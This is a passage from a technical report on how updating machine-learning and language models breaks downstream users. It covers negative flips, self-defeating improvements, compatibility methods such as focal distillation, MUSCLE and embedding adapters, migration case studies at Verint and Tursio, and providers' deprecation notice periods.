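| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

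All nine comparisons contain both gains and losses. In the six where the average rose, the new model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. The highest figure is for instruction-following in the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. A customer who looked only at the average would have seen a gain of 1.9 points and missed the reliable losses on 25 of the 300 questions.

Some changes cancel out over two upgrades. In mathematics, results changed reliably on 23% of the questions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on 24% between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but on only 15% between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have had less to adjust to than one who took each upgrade.

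Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, almost entirely because of formatting. The benchmark's scoring program can mark answers strictly, or loosely after cleaning up superficial formatting. Under loose marking, the gap shrinks to 0.04 points. The number of answers that failed on format alone rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

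Xu and Wu also drew one answer per question from each model, which is closer to how people usually run such tests. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were among the 202 reliable losses, so the single draw missed more than half of the reliable losses, and the other 88 it flagged were doubtful. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), a similar study of smaller models with ten answers per question, found that single answers missed 42% of the reliably changed questions and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

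The percentages in the table don't apply to every kind of work. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had mixed results, since a question that every model always gets right can't show a change. They didn't use MMLU-Pro because only 2 of 30 sampled questions gave mixed results. A customer with mostly easy cases would probably see fewer flips.

A customer's own tasks can also differ so much from public tests that a new model's average score falls on those tasks while rising on the tests. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, a July 2026 post by a company that runs its own model rankings, compares models on 711 office workflows in fields such as travel and manufacturing. The models had to leave a database in exactly the right state, and Toloka ran each task five times. GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of AI agents, but it completed 62.0% of these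 workflow runs successfully, against 65.7% for GPT-5.5, with both models set to medium reasoning effort.

Toloka's staff reviewed the 153 workflows whose results changed most between GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models. In two-thirds of those that got worse, the newer model wrote a wrong value or did something unnecessary, such as opening a duplicate case. Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and the newer models in July, so it can't rule out that changes in OpenAI's serving software contributed.

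### When a better part makes the whole system worse

A consumer that is itself a model can get worse even after its owner retrains it on the new, more accurate outputs. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show this in *Fixes That Fail* and call it a self-defeating improvement.

Let v be the upstream model, w the downstream model that uses its output, and ℓ_v and ℓ_w their losses, meaning their errors on fixed test sets. The owner replaces v with v′, then retrains w on the new outputs to get w′. The improvement is self-defeating if

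ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v) but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w).

To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. In a simplified notation, let L be the downstream model's expected loss, and L* the lowest loss that any model could achieve on its task. Two other losses lie between these. L_v is the lowest that any model could achieve using v's output, and L_H is the lowest that a model of the chosen type, such as a logistic regression, could achieve using that output. Then

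L − L* = (L_v − L*) + (L_H − L_v) + (L − L_H).

Replacing v can't change L*, so if the downstream model gets worse, at least one of the three brackets must have grown.

The first bracket, L_v − L*, is the upstream error. It grows when the new upstream output leaves out information that the downstream task needs. For example, a model that distinguishes cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream model that uses those representations to identify breeds then has less information to work with, and retraining it can't recover the lost detail.

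The downstream approximation error, L_H − L_v, grows when the downstream model's inputs contain the information it needs but the model is too simple to use it. Suppose one model estimates patients' temperatures from a thermal camera, and a second raises an alarm when the estimate is above a single cut-off. The first model misreads dangerously cold patients as feverish, so the alarm catches them too. An improved version reads their temperatures correctly, so the patients in danger are now at both ends of the scale. Retraining the second model can move the cut-off, but a single cut-off can't separate both groups from the healthy patients between them.

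The third bracket, L − L_H, is the downstream estimation error. It grows when a suitable downstream model exists but there is too little training data to find it. Suppose a bank has 600 confirmed cases of money laundering and a model that sorts shops into 300 categories. The old version of that model puts nearly all shops into three categories, with about 200 cases in each. A more accurate version uses all 300, with about two cases in each. The finer categories would help if the bank had enough data, but with so few cases per category, the money-laundering model will mostly fit noise.

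A downstream model that uses two upstream models in effect loses one of its sources if an improvement makes the first give exactly the same answers as the second. Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which two upstream models' errors cancel out, so correcting one model makes the combined result worse.

They tested the idea on a type of system used in self-driving cars. Two cameras take pictures of a street from slightly different positions, and a model estimates how far each point shifts between the two pictures. The distance to a point equals a constant divided by this shift, called the disparity, so nearby points shift more. The system uses the distances to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which other models detect cars and pedestrians.

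Wu and colleagues trained one disparity model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second had a lower average disparity error, at 1.21 against 1.28. The team then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each model's output. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

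| Task and detector | 3D score, old to new disparity model | Bird's-eye score, old to new disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 to 38.75 | 50.34 to 49.30 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 to 32.78 | 43.79 to 42.77 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 to 27.64 | 38.51 to 31.47 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 to 43.10 | 50.49 to 48.29 |

Seven of the eight scores fell. Wu and colleagues attribute the drops for cars to upstream error. The new disparity model had a lower error than the old one within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but a higher error further away (1.20 against about 1.1), and most of the cars were relatively far away.

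That can't explain the losses for pedestrians, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. But the detectors had been trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the new model's output was probably noisier for the distant ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder for the detectors to learn what pedestrians look like. When they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the new disparity model than with the old one. Point-RCNN's 3D score, for example, was 34.20 with the new model and 30.53 with the old.

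Even so, the remedy only brought Point-RCNN's 3D score back to 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had achieved with the old disparity model and all the training data. Frustum PointNet did improve, from 43.02 to 46.14. In both cases, someone had to find the cause and change the training data, which is much more work than rerunning the training program.

The results come from one dataset and have no margins of error, so the losses of about one point for cars could partly be chance, although all four results were worse. The losses of about seven points for pedestrians with Point-RCNN are less likely to be chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better upstream models often improve the models downstream. Their experiment shows that engineers can't take this benefit for granted, but it can't show how common the exceptions are. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), by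 contrast, bases its analysis of systems with several models on the assumption that improving one part never hurts the others.

### When the losses matter

Consumers can reasonably accept a model's new errors in exchange for higher average accuracy when all errors are equally harmful and the new ones fall at random. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose each of the 50 new errors does harm c and each of the 70 corrections prevents harm s. The update is worthwhile if 70s > 50c, meaning that a new error does less than 1.4 times the harm that a correction prevents. When c and s are equal, any rise in accuracy is worthwhile.

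A large improvement can be worth making even if each new failure does more harm than each new success does good. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a standard search method that matches words, with three newer methods and tested each on three sets of questions. Every combination improved overall but also had some negative flips, where BM25 had succeeded and the new method failed. On one set, the method E5 found a relevant passage in its first ten results for 2,959 questions, up from 1,600 with BM25. It gained 1,422 questions and lost 63, so a loss would have to do more than 22 times as much harm as a gain does good before the change made things worse overall.

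Flips can also do less harm downstream. On another set, Irankhah and Arif had a language model answer questions from the passages found. When a newer search method lost the relevant passage, the answer went from right to wrong in only 15% to 21% of cases. In most of these cases, the language model had already answered wrongly with the old passages. Srivastava and colleagues point out that flips on a test set may involve cases that rarely come up in practice, and that losing some compatibility for higher accuracy can be worthwhile when little is at stake.

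But new errors often do more harm than old ones, because people have found ways around the old ones. Suppose analysts have learned to catch 40 of the old model's 100 errors, so the other 60 do harm. The new model corrects 70 errors, including those 40, but makes 50 new ones that nobody is looking for. Together with the 30 old errors that remain, that makes 80 errors that harm the bank instead of 60, even though accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%.

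Errors can also cluster on particular inputs, even when overall accuracy improves. Srivastava and colleagues simulated the update from their receipt example, in which a text reader stops recognising fake company names. They retrained a character reader on five times as much data, but mislabelled some of it by swapping "i" with "l" and "o" with "0", as hurried human labellers might. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital letter Z, whose labels they hadn't changed, fell from 79% to 21%. They estimated that the chance of misreading the fake name "Nlke", spelt with an l, rose from 55% to 86%.

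Breaking the results down by category may not reveal such a cluster. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues mislabelled some of the film reviews that contained the word "comedy". At some levels of mislabelling, the updated model became more accurate in both categories, positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on reviews containing that word.

Cacioli found that new errors cluster by subject in real updates too. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro but got worse at physics, and Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 but got worse at law. A law firm could therefore get worse results from an update that helps most other customers. An update can also make a model vulnerable to attacks that the old version resisted.

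Suppose the 1,000 cases come from ten customers with 100 each, and the old model gets 90 right for each customer. If the flips are spread evenly, each customer loses five right answers and gains seven, so all ten should upgrade. If all 50 losses fall on one customer, that customer drops from 90 right answers to 50 at best, while the other nine lose none. The provider can truthfully report that overall accuracy rose to 92%, but that customer still has good reason to stay on the old version.

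## Ways to make a new model compatible with the old one

A model's owner can avoid some incompatibility by training the new model to keep the old one's correct answers, or by converting the new model's outputs into a form that existing consumers can use. Researchers have developed methods of both kinds, and some work well, but each protects only certain properties, and several require control over the new model's training.

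### Training on the old model's answers

To preserve more of the old model's right answers, Yan and colleagues propose positive-congruent training, which adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σᵢ [α + β · 1(oldᵢ = yᵢ)] · D(xᵢ)

D(xᵢ) = ½ |z_new(xᵢ) − z_old(xᵢ)|²

The first term is the ordinary loss. Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, and p_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the new model gives that label. The term shrinks as this probability approaches 1.

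The second term penalises differences from the old model. The lists z_new and z_old hold the raw scores that the new and old models give every possible label before converting the scores to probabilities, so D is large when the models disagree. The number λ sets the overall weight of this term. Every image gets the base weight α, and images that the old model labelled correctly get the extra weight β. With α = 1 and β = 5, a disagreement is penalised six times as heavily on an image that the old model labelled correctly as on one it labelled incorrectly.

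Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Yan and colleagues call their weighted version focal distillation. They tested it in 2020 by training the image classifier ResNet-18 twice on the same data. The old model's error rate was 30.24%.

| α | β | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (ordinary training) | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
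| 1 | 0 (ordinary distillation) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

The best setting removed almost two-thirds of the flips but raised the error rate slightly. Imitating the old model only where it was right (α = 0) helped much less. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old model's behaviour from all the images, including those the old model got wrong.

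The method worked less well when the versions differed more. When the new model had to learn 1,000 categories instead of 500, flips fell only from 8.05% to 7.07%. When the new model had both a larger design and more training data, one variant of the method cut flips from 3.56% to 2.34% but raised the error rate from 23.8% to 28.6%. Per 100 images, the owner would avoid about one new error but lose between five and six corrections of old ones.

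Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks for each version, old and new, reduced flips to 1.70% without this loss of accuracy. But it takes 16 times as much computing for every image, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems. More recent work often still focuses on image classifiers. For example, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer flips at equal or better accuracy.

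### Averaging the old and new weights

A cheaper method works on the finished models. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, compute each weight of the released model as

w = t · w_old + (1 − t) · w_new

where t is a number from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the result is the new model, and at t = 1 it is the old one. The owner can try many values of t without training again, so if users complain that familiar requests have stopped working, the owner can raise t and release the result.

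One test used the language model RoBERTa to sort messages to a bank's virtual assistant into 77 types of request. The old version was trained on 700 messages and sorted 82.8% of the test messages correctly. The update added 300 training messages.

| How the new version was made | Accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the original RoBERTa on all 1,000 messages | 86.2% | 3.0% |
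| Fine-tuning the old version on all 1,000 messages | 86.3% | 1.6% |
| Averaging the old version with the one above | 85.5% | 0.8% |

Simply starting from the old version removed nearly half of the flips, and averaging halved the rest.

The new model must be trained starting from the old one's weights, because averaging the weights of two separately trained models may produce a model worse than either. When Schumann and colleagues averaged the old version with one fine-tuned afresh from the original RoBERTa, accuracy collapsed over much of the range of t. The two models must also have the same number of weights. In a test with news articles, where the update added a fourth topic to the existing three, averaging produced no fewer flips than fine-tuning afresh.

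### MUSCLE, a compatibility adapter for language models

Companies often adapt a large language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. When the developer releases a new base model, these companies have to retrain the adapter. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) use this retraining to make the new version more compatible with the old one.

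They first train an ordinary adapter for the new base model. They then copy it and train the copy further on the same task, with both the old and the new adapted models as teachers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, the program checks whether the copy's top guess is right. If so, it pulls the copy's probabilities towards the new model's, and if not, towards the old model's. The loss is

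L = (1/n) Σᵢ [mᵢ · KL(oldᵢ, copyᵢ) + (1 − mᵢ) · KL(newᵢ, copyᵢ)]

where n is the number of tokens, and mᵢ is 1 if the copy's guess for token i is wrong and 0 if it is right. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Only the finished copy and the new base model have to run in service.

These are the results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text:

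| Base model update | Accuracy, old to new | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary to MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% to 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% to 6.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% to 71.5% | 78.1% | 10.5% to 6.4% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.4% to 69.8% | 69.9% | 2.5% to 2.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.8% to 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% to 3.3% |

The updates that changed accuracy least caused the most flips. Echterhoff and colleagues also found this pattern on other tasks. Llama 2 was hardly more accurate than Llama 1, but it broke about 10 answers in every 100 and corrected about as many, so a customer who assumes that a minor upgrade needs little checking could be badly wrong. Phi 1 got only a third of the questions right, so its successor had few right answers to break.

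MUSCLE also helped most with the small upgrades, cutting flips by 41% for Llama. But the rise in accuracy can explain more than half of that cut. If the two versions' errors had overlapped as much as before, the higher accuracy alone would have lowered the flip rate to about 7.8%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the copy combines what the two versions learned.

A text has no single correct summary, so the researchers counted a flip whenever a summary's word overlap with a human-written one fell. By this stricter measure, updating from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 made 55% of summaries worse, and MUSCLE reduced that share to 40%.

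All these models are now several generations old. The study also left out updates that change how the model divides text into tokens, as happened between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The loss compares probabilities token by token, so it can't be applied directly to two models that divide the text differently.

### Choosing which stored predictions to change

Some owners mainly need to keep a stock of predictions up to date, such as the labels on a photo collection. They don't have to accept everything a new model says. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, treat each model's label as evidence about the true one and combine the evidence with Bayes' rule:

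P(k | all labels so far) ∝ P(latest label | k) · P(k | earlier labels)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and k is a possible true label. P(latest label | k) is the chance that the model gives the latest label when the true label is k. The owner estimates this chance from a separate set of labelled images.

Suppose predictions from earlier models imply a 60% probability that a photo shows a truck and a 30% probability that it shows a deer. A new model labels it "deer", as it does for 80% of deer and 5% of trucks. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for deer and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for truck, so deer is now eight times as likely as truck. Changing the stored label from truck to deer is worthwhile if the owner thinks that breaking a right label does less than eight times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good.

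The owner can also save computing power by running the new model only on the photos whose labels are most uncertain. Träuble and colleagues measure this uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely.

One simulation covered 16 successive model updates on 25,000 images. Replacing every label at each update caused 24,214 negative flips, in which a correct label became wrong, and left 79.2% of labels correct at the end. Rechecking only some of the images at each update, with a cost ratio of ten, reduced negative flips by 94% to 1,517, while final accuracy was 1.3 points lower at 77.9%. This method needs only the models' outputs.

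### Embeddings that work with an old index

Changing an embedding model normally means recomputing every stored embedding. In 2020, Shen, Xiong and colleagues, in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, proposed a way to avoid this. During training, a face recognition model has two parts: one computes the embedding, and a classifier uses the embedding to name the person. Shen and colleagues train the new embedding part to work with two classifiers, its own and a frozen copy of the old model's:

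L = L(new classifier, new embedding) + λ · L(old classifier, new embedding)

The second term, which they call the influence loss, pushes the new embeddings to place each person roughly where the old classifier expects them.

This was tested on face search by measuring the share of people correctly identified when the system was set to return false matches for 1% of strangers.

| Model for queries | Model for stored faces | Correctly identified |
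|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, trained to be compatible | Old | 67.2% to 70.7% |
| New, trained to be compatible | The same new model | 73.6% to 74.4% |
| New, trained independently | The same new model | 76.9% |

The compatible models improved the search immediately, without recomputing the stored faces. But even after all of them were recomputed, the best compatible model's identification rate was 2.5 points lower than the independent model's. Both *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) and *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) describe such a shortfall as common.

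Compatibility also failed in two of the cases that Shen and colleagues tried, one where the old and new models used very different loss functions and one where the new model's embeddings could not contain negative numbers. But compatibility can last through more than one update. A third version, trained only for compatibility with the second, also worked with the first version's index, though less well than the second did.

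Two models with comparable embeddings can still give different answers. When Yan and colleagues trained their image classifier this way, the negative flip rate fell only from 6.44% to 6.39%.

A company that can't retrain the new model can put an adapter between it and the old index. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, takes a sample of documents with embeddings from both models and looks for the conversion g that minimises

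Σⱼ |g(newⱼ) − oldⱼ|²

The simplest version of g only rotates or reflects the embeddings. In the earlier example, where the new model swapped the numbers assigned to letters about cards and letters about mortgages, g would swap them back. Training an adapter on 20,000 sample documents took a minute or two. Between related models, the adapters recovered about 95% to 99% of the search results that recomputing every embedding would give, and added less than 10 microseconds to each query. Between very different models, the best adapter recovered only 72%.

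Vejendla warns that the method fails if nobody can run the old model to make the pairs. But a company that kept its old index and the original documents already has the old half of each pair and can compute the new half.

A more serious problem is that an adapter can recover 95% of the new model's performance and still be worse than no update. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, compared adapters with the old model instead of the new one. In one upgrade, the old model found 83.4% of the relevant passages in its first ten results and the new one found 88.1%, so an adapter had to recover 94.7% of the new model's performance to match the old one. The best of five types recovered 64%, so keeping the old model would have given the company much better search results.

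Adapters beat the old model in only one of 15 model pairs, two sizes of the recent Qwen3 embedding model, and the gain was less than half a percentage point. The two studies also defined a good result differently. Vejendla counted a result as correct if the new model would have returned it, while Zhao and colleagues used passages already judged relevant to each query, which is closer to what a person searching cares about.

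Zhao and colleagues had more success using the old index to retrieve 50 passages for each query, then having the new model embed any it had not yet processed and rank all 50. In the same upgrade, this came within about a quarter of a point of the new model's performance after the new model had processed only 26% of all passages. It adds a delay, since processing 50 passages took 31 to 187 milliseconds on their hardware.

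The company can estimate the work in advance. If each of m queries brings up K of N passages, the expected share to process is at most

1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With K = 50, a million passages and 6,980 queries, this gives 29.5%. The real figures were 25% to 27%, because some passages come up for many queries. The method spreads the work out but doesn't reduce it, because the company still has to process the remaining passages before it can retire the old index.

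### Converting scores

While a company recomputes its index, part of it holds old embeddings and part holds new ones, and the two models may score similarity on different scales. Byun, Chang and Moon (2026), in *PoTAS*, found an upgrade in which the new model's best score was higher than the old model's for every query. A search that simply merged the two models' results always put a passage or picture from the new part first, even when the right one was in the old part. On average across four upgrades, existing merging methods did worse than the old model alone until at least 70% of the index had moved to the new model.

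Byun and colleagues convert each new score s to a·s + b. They choose a and b so that the top new scores, once converted, have the same average and spread as the top old scores, and they keep adjusting both values as queries arrive. For example, if the top old scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the top new scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.04, then a = 0.5 and b = 0, and a new score of 0.66 becomes 0.33. Averaged over the whole migration, this method put a correct item first for 68.5% of queries. A conversion fitted once, on separate reference data, did so for 60.5%.

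The same idea can protect consumers with fixed thresholds. Let F_old(s) be the share of payments that score s or less under the old model, and F_new(s) the share under the new one. The owner replaces each new score with the old score of the same rank:

s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

In the earlier payment company example, the conversion turns 0.97 into 0.90, so every threshold of 0.90 again selects 1% of payments, including the threshold in the card-limit program that the fraud team doesn't know about. Feedzai's remapping works on a similar principle.

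Converting scores in this way leaves their order unchanged, so it can't undo a negative flip. If the new model ranks a fraudulent payment below the top 1%, it stays there after the conversion. A school that uses a language model to mark essays could add 133 points to every mark after the harshest of the updates described earlier. That would restore the average, but any two essays that had changed places would stay in the new order.

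### Schemas and tests written by consumers

Schema checks and tests written by consumers can catch an incompatibility before it does harm, but can't remove it. A consumer's test can cover behaviour as well as format. The consumer gives the model's owner sample inputs and the outputs it needs, and the owner checks each new version against them before release. The finance department that keeps a blacklist of fake company names could submit a receipt from "G00gle llc." and require the text reader to preserve the zeros. If a new version failed this test, the owner would still have to decide whether to fix the model, delay the release or tell the department to change its blacklist.

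### Old errors, unknown consumers and hosted models

A model that learns from its predecessor can also learn the predecessor's mistakes. Phi 1 got 3.4% of the answers right on a test of school mathematics, and using it as one of MUSCLE's teachers lowered the accuracy of Phi 1's successor from 30.0% to 27.0%. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that biases could carry over in the same way, but they did not test this. They also argue that if the new model will be wrong anyway, it may as well repeat the old model's mistake, since users may have learned to work around it. This is reasonable for honest users, but an attacker may have learned to exploit the same mistake.

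Focal distillation and weight averaging both pull the new model towards the old one, even where the old one was wrong. Score conversion, schema checks and consumers' tests mostly avoid this problem because they don't train the new model to imitate the old one. Träuble and colleagues' method avoids it only partly, because an owner who demands strong evidence before changing a label will also keep some wrong ones.

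A harder problem is that the owner doesn't know who uses the model. Focal distillation protects correct answers of the kind found in the training data. If a bank uses a language model's refusals to identify distressing letters, the loss won't preserve those refusals unless the provider thinks to include such letters. Consumers' tests protect only the consumers who submit them. To help consumers the owner doesn't know about, a method has to keep some property of the model stable for everyone, as score conversion does for the overall distribution of scores and compatible training does for the embedding space.

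Customers of hosted models usually can't use methods that change the model's weights or training. They would have to persuade the provider, which may not want to accept lower accuracy for all its customers to spare some of them a migration. Vejendla makes a similar case against compatible training, arguing that developers should be free to build the best model they can. Customers can still use embedding adapters, score conversion, selective updating of stored predictions, schema checks and their own tests, because these need only the model's outputs.

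If the old language model would have answered a fresh request correctly and the new one gets it wrong, none of these will recover the right answer. A customer could send each request to both versions and choose between the answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists this among the existing ways to reduce flips. But the customer would have to pay for two models, and Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably shows, across tasks, which new answers are broken. The approach also stops working when the provider retires the old snapshot.

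## Testing, approving and moving to a new version

Replacing a deployed model is often slow. Training the new model to be compatible with the old one, or converting its scores, can reduce the damage it does, but the owner of each system that uses the model still has to check that the new version works for them and then make the switch. One company needed a couple of months for its first switch and a couple of weeks for later ones. In a much larger sample of open-source projects, most developers changed models only after the old one had been shut down, although the change usually took a few lines of code.

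### The stages of a migration

A migration begins when a new model exists and ends when every consumer uses it. Each consumer's owner usually goes through five stages:

1. The team chooses a candidate, either the successor that the provider recommends or another company's model.
2. It tests the candidate on its own cases, and adjusts prompts, thresholds or training data until the results are good enough.
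3. Someone approves the change. This may be a manager, a legal or security department, or a regulator.
4. Programmers change the code that calls the model.
5. The team rolls out the new version, often to a small share of users first.

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching live traffic. The *Gemini migration guide*, a post on a Google forum, adds a load test, which checks whether the new version can handle the application's volume of requests.

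If the owner of a model waits for all its consumers, the migration takes as long as the slowest of them:

T = maxⱼ (choiceⱼ + testingⱼ + approvalⱼ + codeⱼ + rolloutⱼ)

where j runs over the consumers and each term is a number of days. Suppose a model has 100 consumers, and each has a 95% chance of finishing within 60 days. If they work independently, the chance that all 100 finish in time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An owner who waits for everyone will therefore nearly always wait much longer than a typical consumer needs.

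### Choosing a replacement at Verint

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that mainly helps call centre staff answer customers' questions. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The model receives a question and source texts, and returns an answer in XML, a format that marks each part of a text with tags. The answer includes a flag that means "I don't know". Verint has over a dozen products built on language models, and has had to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months.

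The team chose the replacement in six steps. First, it listed the 11 models that had passed Verint's internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Many others had failed. Second, it dropped models that couldn't reliably produce the required XML, including both of OpenAI's openly released candidates, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but the team fixed it by adding examples of correct output to the prompt.

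Third, the team ran the remaining models on test questions and counted correct answers and "I don't know" replies. Fourth, it dropped models that were too slow or that it couldn't confidently say were better than the old one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku, but its median response took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for Haiku. Fifth, the team checked for unwanted phrases such as "according to the sources". Qwen3-32B used these in 7.5% of its answers to Verint's own test questions when it reasoned before answering and in 2.1% when it didn't, so the team turned reasoning off. Sixth, the team picked a set of models that covered every region and type of input.

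Counting correct answers was difficult because the answers were free text. Three people graded 146 of them together, then used those grades to measure the accuracy of several automatic graders. On Verint's own questions, the best one accepted 90.5% of the right answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If c is the true share of right answers, the share q that this grader accepts should be

q = 0.905c + 0.375(1 − c)

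which gives c = (q − 0.375) / 0.53. A model that passes the grader 5 percentage points more often than another is therefore about 9 points better in truth. Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this correction, which also allows for the small number of human grades.

The human grading has to be done only once for each set of questions, so later migrations should take less work. But the automatic grader was itself a prompt for a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired from its own platform in June 2026. A company that relies on such a grader has to migrate it too and measure its accuracy again.

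Five models reached the last step:

| Model | Price | Non-US regions covered (of 4) | Processes files | Gain in correct answers on Verint's questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | High | 1 | Yes | 12.8 |
| Nova Pro | High | 2 | Yes | 5.6 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Middle | 1 | Yes | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Low | 4 | No | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Middle | 1 | No | 9.1 |

The most accurate model was expensive and unavailable in three of the four regions. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. Claude 3 Haiku had processed files and covered all four regions by itself, so its retirement left Verint with two models to maintain instead of one.

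Verint's old prompt, written for Claude 3 Haiku, caused less trouble than the earlier evidence on model behaviour might suggest. The team tried to improve it for Nova 2 Lite by following Amazon's advice by hand, using Amazon's automatic rewriting tool, and running an optimisation program called MIPROv2. No version was clearly better on both Verint's questions and a public test set, HotpotQA. Amazon's tool produced a prompt that lowered the share of correct answers on HotpotQA by about 3 points. The MIPROv2 prompts raised the share of correct answers on Verint's questions by 7 to 8 points, but they also raised the rate of "I don't know" replies from 2% to about 7% and brought no gain on HotpotQA. Casey and colleagues concluded that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well.

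### Rewriting prompts at Tursio

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports more trouble with old prompts at Tursio, whose search product turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023, and it passed all its tests. With the same prompts, it passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Both newer models sometimes left out instructions to sort or group the results, or used column names that weren't in the database. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which the rest of the program couldn't interpret.

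A test failure rate of 2% or 3% was enough to break Tursio's automated release process. Small error rates also add up, because each question to the product triggers 33 language model calls on average. If one call in 1,000 went wrong, and any wrong call spoiled the result, about 3.2% of questions would fail (1 − 0.999³³).

The team rewrote its prompts to state rules that GPT-4-32k had inferred. The prompts grew from a few lines to a page, with formatting rules and worked examples. GPT-4.1 passed every test with the new prompts.

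To prepare for the next model change, the team also collected 110 questions based on customers' real workloads, including some that had failed in earlier changes. It now runs these on each new model, rewriting the prompts that fail and retesting until all the questions pass, and then runs the product's full set of tests. This procedure has cut migration time from a couple of months for the first migration to a couple of weeks, so much of the original delay came from having no procedure and no suitable test questions.

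Verint's prompt carried over and Tursio's didn't, partly because the two companies measured different things. Verint compared the average number of correct answers, which can rise despite negative flips, while Tursio checked whether cases that used to work still did. Verint could also drop any model that handled its prompt badly, and it dropped several.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* found that instructions about meaning transfer reliably between models, while instructions that enforce an output format need adapting. Verint's prompt mostly tells the model to answer from the sources, and its failures, with both GPT-OSS models and at first with Qwen3-32B, were in the output format. Tursio's prompts ask for exact pieces of a database query, so even a small deviation counts as an error.

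### How much notice providers give

Customers of a hosted model have to test, approve and move to a new version before the provider retires the old one. Providers retire old versions partly to free capacity for new models. Notice periods vary widely. The policies here come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations* (as of December 2025). The date of Google's recent case comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements.

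| Provider | Stated policy | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months, ending 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, ending 30 November 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | An earliest possible shutdown date for each stable model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, ending 1 December 2026 |

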